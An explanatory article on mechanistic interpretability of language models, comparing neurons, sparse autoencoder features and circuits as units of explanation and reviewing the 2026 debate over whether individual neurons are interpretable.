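# Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and whole-model circuits as explanations of language models

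## What neurons, learned features and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers design a large language model's training process but do not write its computations by hand. Training sets the billions of numerical weights that the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of such a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal against the network's behaviour.

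Much of the dispute in the field is about the first step, choosing which units to study. Some researchers study the network's own neurons. Others think that single neurons mix too many things together, so they train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to find cleaner units called features. Researchers also trace how units affect one another from input to output, and they call the result a circuit. A circuit can consist of neurons or features, so circuits are not strictly an alternative to either.

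### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. These vectors are the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer $i$ updates the stream by plain addition:

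$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. For example, one of Arora and colleagues' test items is the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like". The next verb should be "does", not "do", because its subject is the singular "athlete", five words back. Attention has to carry that fact to the last position, where the MLP blocks can then transform it.

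### The gated neuron

A neuron is one hidden unit of the MLP. In older transformers it computed a weighted sum of the MLP's input and passed the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed multiplying two weighted sums together, with the nonlinearity on only one of them. The variant with the name SwiGLU became standard in open models, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those that use it. For neuron $k$ and MLP input $x$ (a rescaled copy of the residual stream), the activation is

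$$h_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and the whole block's output is

$$m = \sum_k h_k\, w_k .$$

The vectors $g_k$, $u_k$ and $w_k$ come from three weight matrices, which *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) calls the gate, up and down projections. Training fixes these matrices, so only $h_k$ changes from token to token, and all a neuron does to the residual stream is add a multiple of $w_k$. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by the AI company Anthropic, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

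SiLU($t$) is close to $t$ when $t$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $t$ is large and negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. Suppose the gate sum is 3, which gives SiLU(3) ≈ 2.86. If the up sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds 5.7 times $w_k$. If the up sum is −2, the neuron adds −5.7 times $w_k$. When the gate sum is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the same two up sums give activations of only −0.28 and 0.28.

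A gated neuron can therefore have two functions, one for each sign of its activation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calls each sign a "neuron pole", and recent work tends to examine the two poles separately. The sign matters for a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds $-w$, which promotes the token "John". It does so both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel.

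Neurons are singled out over individual entries of the residual stream because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. If one rotated the coordinates of a word embedding and applied the reverse rotation to the weights that read it, the model would be identical, so no single coordinate of the embedding has a claim to meaning. The nonlinearity prevents the same rotation from being applied to neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call coordinates that are distinguished in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a single neuron has a meaning, but does not guarantee that it has one.

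### Polysemanticity and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out that how common such neurons are depends partly on what one counts as a single concept. For example, the two kinds of input that activate the "John" neuron look unrelated, but the same name is the right continuation for both.

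Superposition is the best-known hypothesis about the cause. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen by training very small networks to squeeze a list of concepts $x$ through a shorter list of hidden values $h$ and then rebuild it:

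$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose there are three concepts, A, B and C, equally important and equally rare, and only two hidden units. The best arrangement is then an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. One way to orient it gives these values:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
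| A | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 takes the value 0.5 for both A and B. A researcher who collected the texts that raise neuron 2 would find A texts and B texts, which have nothing in common, and would call the neuron polysemantic. Neuron 2 is negative only for C. Neuron 1 has opposite signs for A and B. Rotating the triangle would change how the neurons mix the concepts, but no rotation gives each of the three concepts its own neuron.

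The network loses surprisingly little by this. It measures how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the two hidden values with that concept's direction. If only A is present, the hidden values are (0.87, 0.5), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, which leaves exactly the right values. If A and B are present together, the hidden values add up to (0, 1) and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network finds the right two concepts, but at half strength. If all three are present, the hidden values cancel to (0, 0) and the network detects none of them.

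So the scheme is useful only when concepts are rare. If each concept is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 1% of the cases where any is present. Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity when they trained a network. When concepts were common, the network kept the most important ones, as many as it had hidden units, and dropped the rest. As concepts became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, but only if it had the final ReLU.

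The two hidden units in this example are neurons only in a loose sense, because no nonlinearity acts on them. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Some neurons in this version represented a single concept and others represented several, sometimes within the same network. Neurons that represented several concepts became more common as concepts became rarer. They cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

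Polysemanticity and superposition are different, although people often treat the first as proof of the second. Superposition means representing more concepts than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways neurons can be polysemantic without it. In the simplest, two neurons store two concepts along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are orthogonal, but both neurons respond to both concepts.

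Bricken and colleagues give another case, based on how language models learn. In it, four concepts are equally common, never occur together, and each call for a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because its loss is lower.

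Whether superposition explains the neurons of real language models remains open. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because interference there would produce too much noise. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, attributes the mixed neurons in the early image model that made polysemanticity famous to problems with its architecture.

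### Learned features

If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, a researcher needs a way to recover the directions from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that attempts this. It takes an activation vector $z$ from one place in the model, which may be the residual stream, the MLP's neurons or the output of a block. Its encoder turns $z$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and its decoder rebuilds $z$ from them:

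$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of $f$ measures how active that feature is on the token in question. Training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the form that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*:

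$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat z \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\alpha$ leaves fewer features active on each token, so the list of active features is shorter and easier to read, but the reconstruction of $z$ is less accurate. In the two-neuron example, a good SAE would learn three features that point to the corners of the triangle, and would turn the hidden values (0.87, 0.5) back into "A is present, B and C are not". Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 in detail.

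An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so the features always leave a remainder, $z - \hat z$, unexplained. The loss also doesn't depend on what the rest of the model does with the activations, so an SAE can in principle learn a feature that describes the activations well but that the model hardly uses.

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so that it can replace the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders because it is hard to follow a computation through an MLP from one SAE feature to the next. A typical SAE feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature helps predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

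### Correlation, use and ablation

A unit may be active whenever a text mentions Paris without the model relying on it to answer questions about Paris. The same problem affects probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. The information may be only a by-product of another computation.

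The texts that activate a unit can also fail to show what the unit does. Much earlier work relied on automated descriptions of when a neuron fires, but one such description of the "John" neuron does not mention "John".

Researchers can test whether a unit contributes to an output by intervening on it. In an ablation, they run the model again with the unit set to zero, or to its average value over some dataset, and compare the outputs. If the answer about Paris gets worse, the unit was contributing to it. Zero is simple, but if the unit is rarely near zero in normal operation, setting it there may put the model in a state it never otherwise reaches, and the damage will overstate the unit's role. Ablation can also understate that role when other parts of the network do the same job or compensate for the unit's loss.

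### Circuits and how to score them

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are units such as neurons or SAE features, and each directed edge has a weight that measures how strongly one node influences another. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

To test a circuit one needs a numerical score for the behaviour it should explain. For the sentence about the athlete, the score could be the logit of "does" minus the logit of "do". Write $s(M)$ for the average score of the intact model and $s(\varnothing)$ for the score when every candidate node is ablated. Let $s(C)$ be the score when only the circuit $C$ is left running, and $s(\bar C)$ the score when the circuit is ablated and the other nodes are left running. Then

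$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s(C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{s(\bar C) - s(\varnothing)}{s(M) - s(\varnothing)} .$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The name "completeness" can be misleading, because a lower number means a more complete circuit. In a made-up example, the intact model scores 5, the model with everything ablated scores 1, the circuit alone scores 4.6, and the model without the circuit scores 1.4. Faithfulness is then (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1.

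A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be a poor explanation. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce "does", a circuit containing only one group scores near 1 on faithfulness. But when that group is ablated, the other still produces the right verb, so completeness also stays near 1, which shows that the circuit is missing the other group. The choice of candidate nodes also limits what a score shows. In a test of MLP neurons, attention keeps running throughout, so a high faithfulness score is not evidence that the circuit explains what attention did.

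Both numbers depend on how researchers do the ablation. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that faithfulness changes with the method used, and that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task while doing badly on individual prompts.

### Units and scopes

A researcher explaining a model chooses a unit and a scope for the explanation. These choices are easy to confuse, but any unit can be used with any scope. The unit can be a neuron, a learned feature, or a piece of the weights, meaning one of the simpler components into which some methods split a weight matrix.

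| Unit | One site in the model | One prompt, traced end to end | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron | What makes a neuron fire and what it adds | The neurons behind one answer | How neurons connect in general |
| Learned feature | The features an SAE finds in one layer | An attribution graph, which shows which features drove which on that prompt | Virtual weights, the fixed strengths of direct connections between features |
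| Piece of the weights | What one component of a matrix computes | The components that one answer needs | The components as an account of the whole network |

Some work doesn't fit exactly into any one column. For example, Arora and colleagues found their subject–verb circuits using 300 pairs of training sentences per task, so the circuits cover more than one prompt but far fewer than all prompts.

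The word "global" is confusing here because researchers use it in two senses. It can mean that a graph spans the whole model, from the input tokens through every layer to the output, or that a description holds for all prompts. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) uses the second sense when it contrasts attribution graphs, which explain a specific example, with "global circuit analysis", which would let one reason about the model more broadly. An attribution graph spans the whole model but may be valid for only one prompt, while a good description of one neuron can hold for every prompt but cover almost none of the model. The terms "whole-model" and "prompt-independent" distinguish the two senses.

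## The case for studying individual neurons

Neurons have an advantage over learned features because they are parts of the model itself. The output of an MLP block is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. Researchers can ablate a neuron in the real model without first training a second network. Much of the field turned to learned features anyway, because most neurons looked impossible to understand. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this judgement was mistaken, at least for current models.

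### Why researchers set neurons aside

Two measurements from 2023 show how poor neurons seemed at the time as units of explanation. In the first, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. An "explainer" model receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation on each, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). A language model then uses the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, which the team calculated on a mixture of random text and the passages that activated the neuron most.

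When OpenAI announced the work, it published explanations for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata, who started the project, later wrote that about 1.7% of the neurons (roughly 5,200) were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

A low score can mean that the neuron has no simple explanation, or that it has one that GPT-4 failed to find. OpenAI had evidence for both. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans, and scores rose when the explainer was a more capable model or revised its explanation after generating counterexamples. But scores also rose when the researchers trained the model being explained with a different activation function, so the neurons themselves were partly responsible for the low scores.

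*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) puts these explanations through two stricter tests. If a neuron's explanation is "references to Canada", the first test checks whether the neuron activates on all texts that refer to Canada and on no others. The second checks whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles references to Canada. Even for the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident, the first test found high error rates and the second found little or no causal effect.

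The other measurement relied on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team, rated neurons and SAE features from their one-layer model without knowing which were which. The team worried that many neurons seem to respond to a single thing if one reads only the texts that activate them most, so they divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Scores, which Cammarata says could run up to 14, depended on how confident the rater was in a hypothesis, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the activating texts and the tokens that the unit promoted. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could form no hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval scored 12.

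The gap between neurons and features was smaller in an automated test. The team gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, an explanation of a neuron or feature and asked whether it promoted particular tokens. Claude was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for features, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The weakness of this evidence is that it comes from a small model, with one layer and 512 neurons to cover all of its training text. Neurons in a model that small might well be less specialised than those in a large one. Bills and colleagues studied neurons from a 2019 model, which lacks the gated design that is now standard.

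### Cammarata's account of mixed neurons

Superposition was an explanation of some odd neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, before it was a theory about language models. Cammarata helped find the best-known examples, and in October 2026 he argued that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted them.

The most famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese summary of the essay, Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels make its activation negative.

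According to the summary, the earlier mistake came from the tools. To see what a neuron detected, researchers had a program adjust an image until the neuron was as active as possible. The model's training images included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the results, and researchers concluded that the neuron detected animals. Cammarata's group constrained the program to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and examined the neuron's negative pole as well as its positive one.

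The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had taken this to mean that the network stored the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. In Leiphone's account, the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides, which is useful for recognising cars as well as dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition predicts.

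Correcting two examples removes some evidence for superposition but doesn't show that it is absent. Cammarata's broader evidence comes from training new versions of the model. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in the small versions might cover many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the usual response to a shortage of neurons, the small versions should have had more neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

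In a more extreme test described by Leiphone, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable, and one replaced ten curve detectors that had each covered a different angle. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may seem, because the toy networks that made superposition plausible used it only for rare concepts, and curves appear in almost every photograph. Superposition is more likely in a language model than in a layer that detects curves, because a language model has to handle a vast number of names and facts that rarely occur together.

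Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron first learns to detect one thing during training, then branches out to related things, and those branches may branch again. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates the idea with a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers that gradually extends until it also responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it detected two unrelated things.

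Under superposition, a network puts concepts together in a neuron because they don't interfere, and many other groupings would have worked nearly as well. Researchers therefore learn little from the grouping and have to separate the concepts before studying them. Under recursive generalization, each concept added to a neuron is somehow related to what the neuron already did, so the neuron is worth studying as it is.

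An imaginative person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact, so the training history is better evidence than the chain. It shows whether the intermediate steps occurred, and in what order. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find, and saw them begin responding to things closely related to what they already responded to. He reports the same pattern everywhere he has looked, though he calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

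### How many neurons have one main job

Cammarata's best-known figure for language models comes from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits, his team estimated that about 90% of neuron poles had a single main job, although many of these also had related minor uses. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

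The 90% figure depends on how many of the weaker activations one examines. A neuron for the *Titanic* fires strongly on text about the *Titanic*, but it may also fire weakly on text about other voyages, or about steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. A strict rater could count several concepts for each of these neurons where a lenient rater could count one.

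It also depends on what counts as a job. Cammarata's example is a neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages. Some apparent extra jobs were mistakes by the software, which judged context only from the preceding text. For example, several of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 3% of poles were arbitrary mixtures.

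The rise from a median of 0 out of 14 to 90% with one main job does not measure progress on a single scale, because the tests, models and tools differed. Bricken and colleagues gave weak activations the same representation as strong ones, while Cammarata generally gives them less weight. The two numbers are therefore not enough to separate the effect of better neurons from the effect of an easier test.

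Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little compared with why things share a neuron. That seems right for learning how a network organises its concepts, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to use a neuron as an alarm for a dangerous topic, because weak and loosely related activations would be false alarms. On November 28, 2026, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure and invited Goodfire to point out any mistakes in the group's work so far.

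### How much the weak activations matter

If weak activations contribute little to the model's output, that is a good reason to discount them. Tigges and colleagues tested whether this is the case in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose MLP layers consist of many small blocks called experts. A component called the router chooses a few experts for each token, and a "shared" expert also runs on every token.

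The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each token, the team kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later parts of the network came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

If the loss were 2 nats per token, a made-up but ordinary value, a rise of 2.9% would be 0.058 nats. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens would then fall by about 6%. That is a modest decline after deleting more than nine tenths of the activations. But it is an average over a lot of text, so the model could still do much worse on a small number of difficult predictions.

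To test whether the result holds beyond this one model, the researchers at inneratom-ai studied 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models and the rest were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. For each model, the researchers measured how many neurons they had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token.

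| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Which of the two trends matters depends on the purpose. A larger model lets a researcher ignore a larger fraction of the network on a given token, but it also has more neurons to read if the goal is to account for everything that contributed to that token. For one token of Gemma 3's largest model, that would mean reading 286,000 neurons. The answer to a particular question may depend on far fewer, and Arora and colleagues built small circuits out of neurons on that basis.

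The study also found that the 7.8% figure makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B look sparser than it is. Tigges and colleagues never removed neurons from the shared expert, and with those neurons counted, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same limit.

The router may also make neurons in the experts look more selective than they are. Their strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends to it, which may already resemble one another. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model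 that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there.

An individual neuron may still have a describable role, but sparsity alone is a poor argument for studying neurons, because even if each one is described, a great many still act together on every token.

### Modes and descriptions

Tigges and colleagues have separate evidence about what individual neurons do. They study how a neuron works within the network, without requiring the texts that activate it to be about the same subject. They identify which earlier neurons drive it on a given occasion and which later neurons use its output, and they call this small neighbourhood a subcircuit. They then cluster similar subcircuits from many occasions, and each cluster is a "mode", or one computational function of the neuron.

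Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more to the output than the rest. One exception responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but the neurons they found with more than one important mode had only a few.

This approach counts modes instead of topics. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the network treats them in the same way. By the older standard, a neuron that fires on both would be polysemantic. Counting modes is reasonable if the aim is to explain the network's computation, but a count of modes cannot directly refute an earlier count of topics.

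The team then used AI agents to investigate neurons and describe them in ordinary language, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model reads the description and a passage, and decides whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicts the neuron's activation on each token. In the range where the neuron is highly active, its predictions recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. In other words, if a perfect result would undo 0.010 of the added loss, the simulated activations undid 0.0073.
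- **Synthesis.** A model uses the description to write new text. Its text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these figures. A description as vague as "American geography" would probably be enough to separate passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones, which will mostly be about something else. A harder test would replace the random passages with ones on a similar subject, such as Utah. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues similarly complained that, for units that rarely fire, scoring on top examples and random text mostly tests whether one can distinguish large activations from zero.

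Simulation is much more demanding, because the description has to predict when and how strongly the neuron fires within a passage, and the test of that prediction is the model's own performance. In 2023, GPT-4's most confident explanations had hardly any causal effect. Recovering 73% of the damage is a large improvement, although the result applies only to strong activations.

### What a neuron adds

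A gated neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of its output vector $w$, so it has at most two kinds of output, however many different texts activate it. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, started from this fact and argued that neurons look much simpler when one considers what they contribute as well as what makes them fire.

To read an output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens takes into account how later layers transform $w$ before the model produces an output. Comparing $w$ directly with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens would ignore those layers.

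The J-lens includes an estimate of this. Researchers measure how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ would alter the residual stream at the final layer $L$. The full set of these sensitivities is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many token positions gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial r^{(L)}}{\partial r^{(\ell)}}\right]$$

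If $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final vector into logits, then, leaving aside a final rescaling step, the scores for a vector $v$ at layer $\ell$ are

$$W_U\, J_\ell\, v .$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that $v$ typically makes more likely. When $v$ is the whole residual stream, the lens can reveal a step that never appears in the model's output. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, gives the example of asking Qwen how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The top entry in the lens is "spiders", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When $v$ is $w$, or $-w$ for a neuron's negative pole, the same calculation gives a short list of words that describes what the neuron adds.

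Shone and Dunlap used this to answer three objections to neurons.

The first objection is that a neuron fires on several unrelated inputs. Their "John" neuron does, but it contributes the same name each time. The serious problem would arise if a neuron's output vector promoted two unrelated concepts together, because we couldn't tell which one the model was using. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

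This figure does not show that 99% of neurons are monosemantic, because a much larger number of neurons could still respond to unrelated things. It also has a version of the threshold problem, because someone has to decide when two concepts are unrelated.

The second objection is that a concept's representation seems to change from one layer to the next. If so, the same output vector would mean one thing in layer 10 and another in layer 20, and it would be hard to relate neurons across the model. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving a neuron's output to a different layer, and found that it keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One might hope for this because all layers of a transformer add to the same running vector, but the design does not guarantee it.

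The third objection, which Shone and Dunlap accept, is that facts are spread over many neurons. A model recalls a fact by several paths at once, so switching off a few neurons often leaves enough others to produce the right answer, and making the model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many. But the neurons along those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact. Although no single neuron stores the fact, a researcher can therefore work out how the model recalls it more easily than they can remove it.

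Much of this depends on how well the J-lens works. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, it describes what a vector does in a typical context, and later layers may treat the vector differently on a particular prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that derivatives from some token positions corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A bad reading from the original lens could make a neuron's output look more mixed than it is, or hide a second concept. Shone and Dunlap's experiments, in which they switched neurons off or moved their outputs, are valuable because they test the readings against the model's behaviour. In a companion article, Shone and Dunlap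 also tried neurons as detectors and steering tools.

### Unusual text and combinations of neurons

People often want interpretability for when a model does something nobody expected. A description that works on familiar text may fail on the unfamiliar text where a model is most likely to misbehave. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) therefore asked what texts Goodfire had used, and suggested that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

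It also suggests texts to try, including jailbreaks, gibberish, the "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and documents such as system prompts that developers especially emphasize in training. Another suggestion is to invent a random environment, show the model a series of observations from it and ask for the next one. The model could not have learned the pattern in training, so a neuron's usual meaning might be of little help.

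Tigges and colleagues' synthesis test goes a little way towards answering this, because the texts their descriptions produced were more extreme than anything in the corpus. However, it tests whether a description identifies what activates the neuron most. A description that captured the neuron's main role would pass easily even if it missed a second role that appears only during a jailbreak.

Several researchers outside Goodfire had more general doubts. *MIT Technology Review* collected their reactions to Cammarata's essay, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that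 works on AI alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are about different things, so they don't contradict each other. One could have a good label for every neuron in a model and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an argument or a piece of code. In response to the reactions, Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

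A combination of neurons did matter in at least one clear case. Bricken and colleagues found a direction across the 512 neurons of their one-layer model that was highly specific to Hebrew when strongly active and that made Hebrew characters more likely. They searched for a neuron with Hebrew text among its top examples and found none. Describing every neuron in the model from its top examples would therefore not have revealed anything specific to Hebrew.

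## The case for sparse autoencoder features

The main argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts researchers haven't thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE only on activations, and it learned the Hebrew direction as well as features for DNA sequences and legal language. A probe can detect a concept only if a researcher has already thought of it and collected labelled examples. An SAE needs no labels, and it produces thousands or millions of candidate concepts at once. Each has a direction that researchers can name, search for and add to the model's activations.

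In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that the method also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had 34 million features. They steered the model by holding a feature at a fixed value while it wrote. When they held the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

### What researchers do with features

Alibaba's Qwen team trained SAEs on every layer of seven of its models for *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In one example, a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The team ranked the features by how active they were on the faulty answer, found a very active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. The team also uses features to compare benchmarks without scoring any answers. If the questions in two benchmarks activate largely the same features, the benchmarks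 probably test similar abilities.

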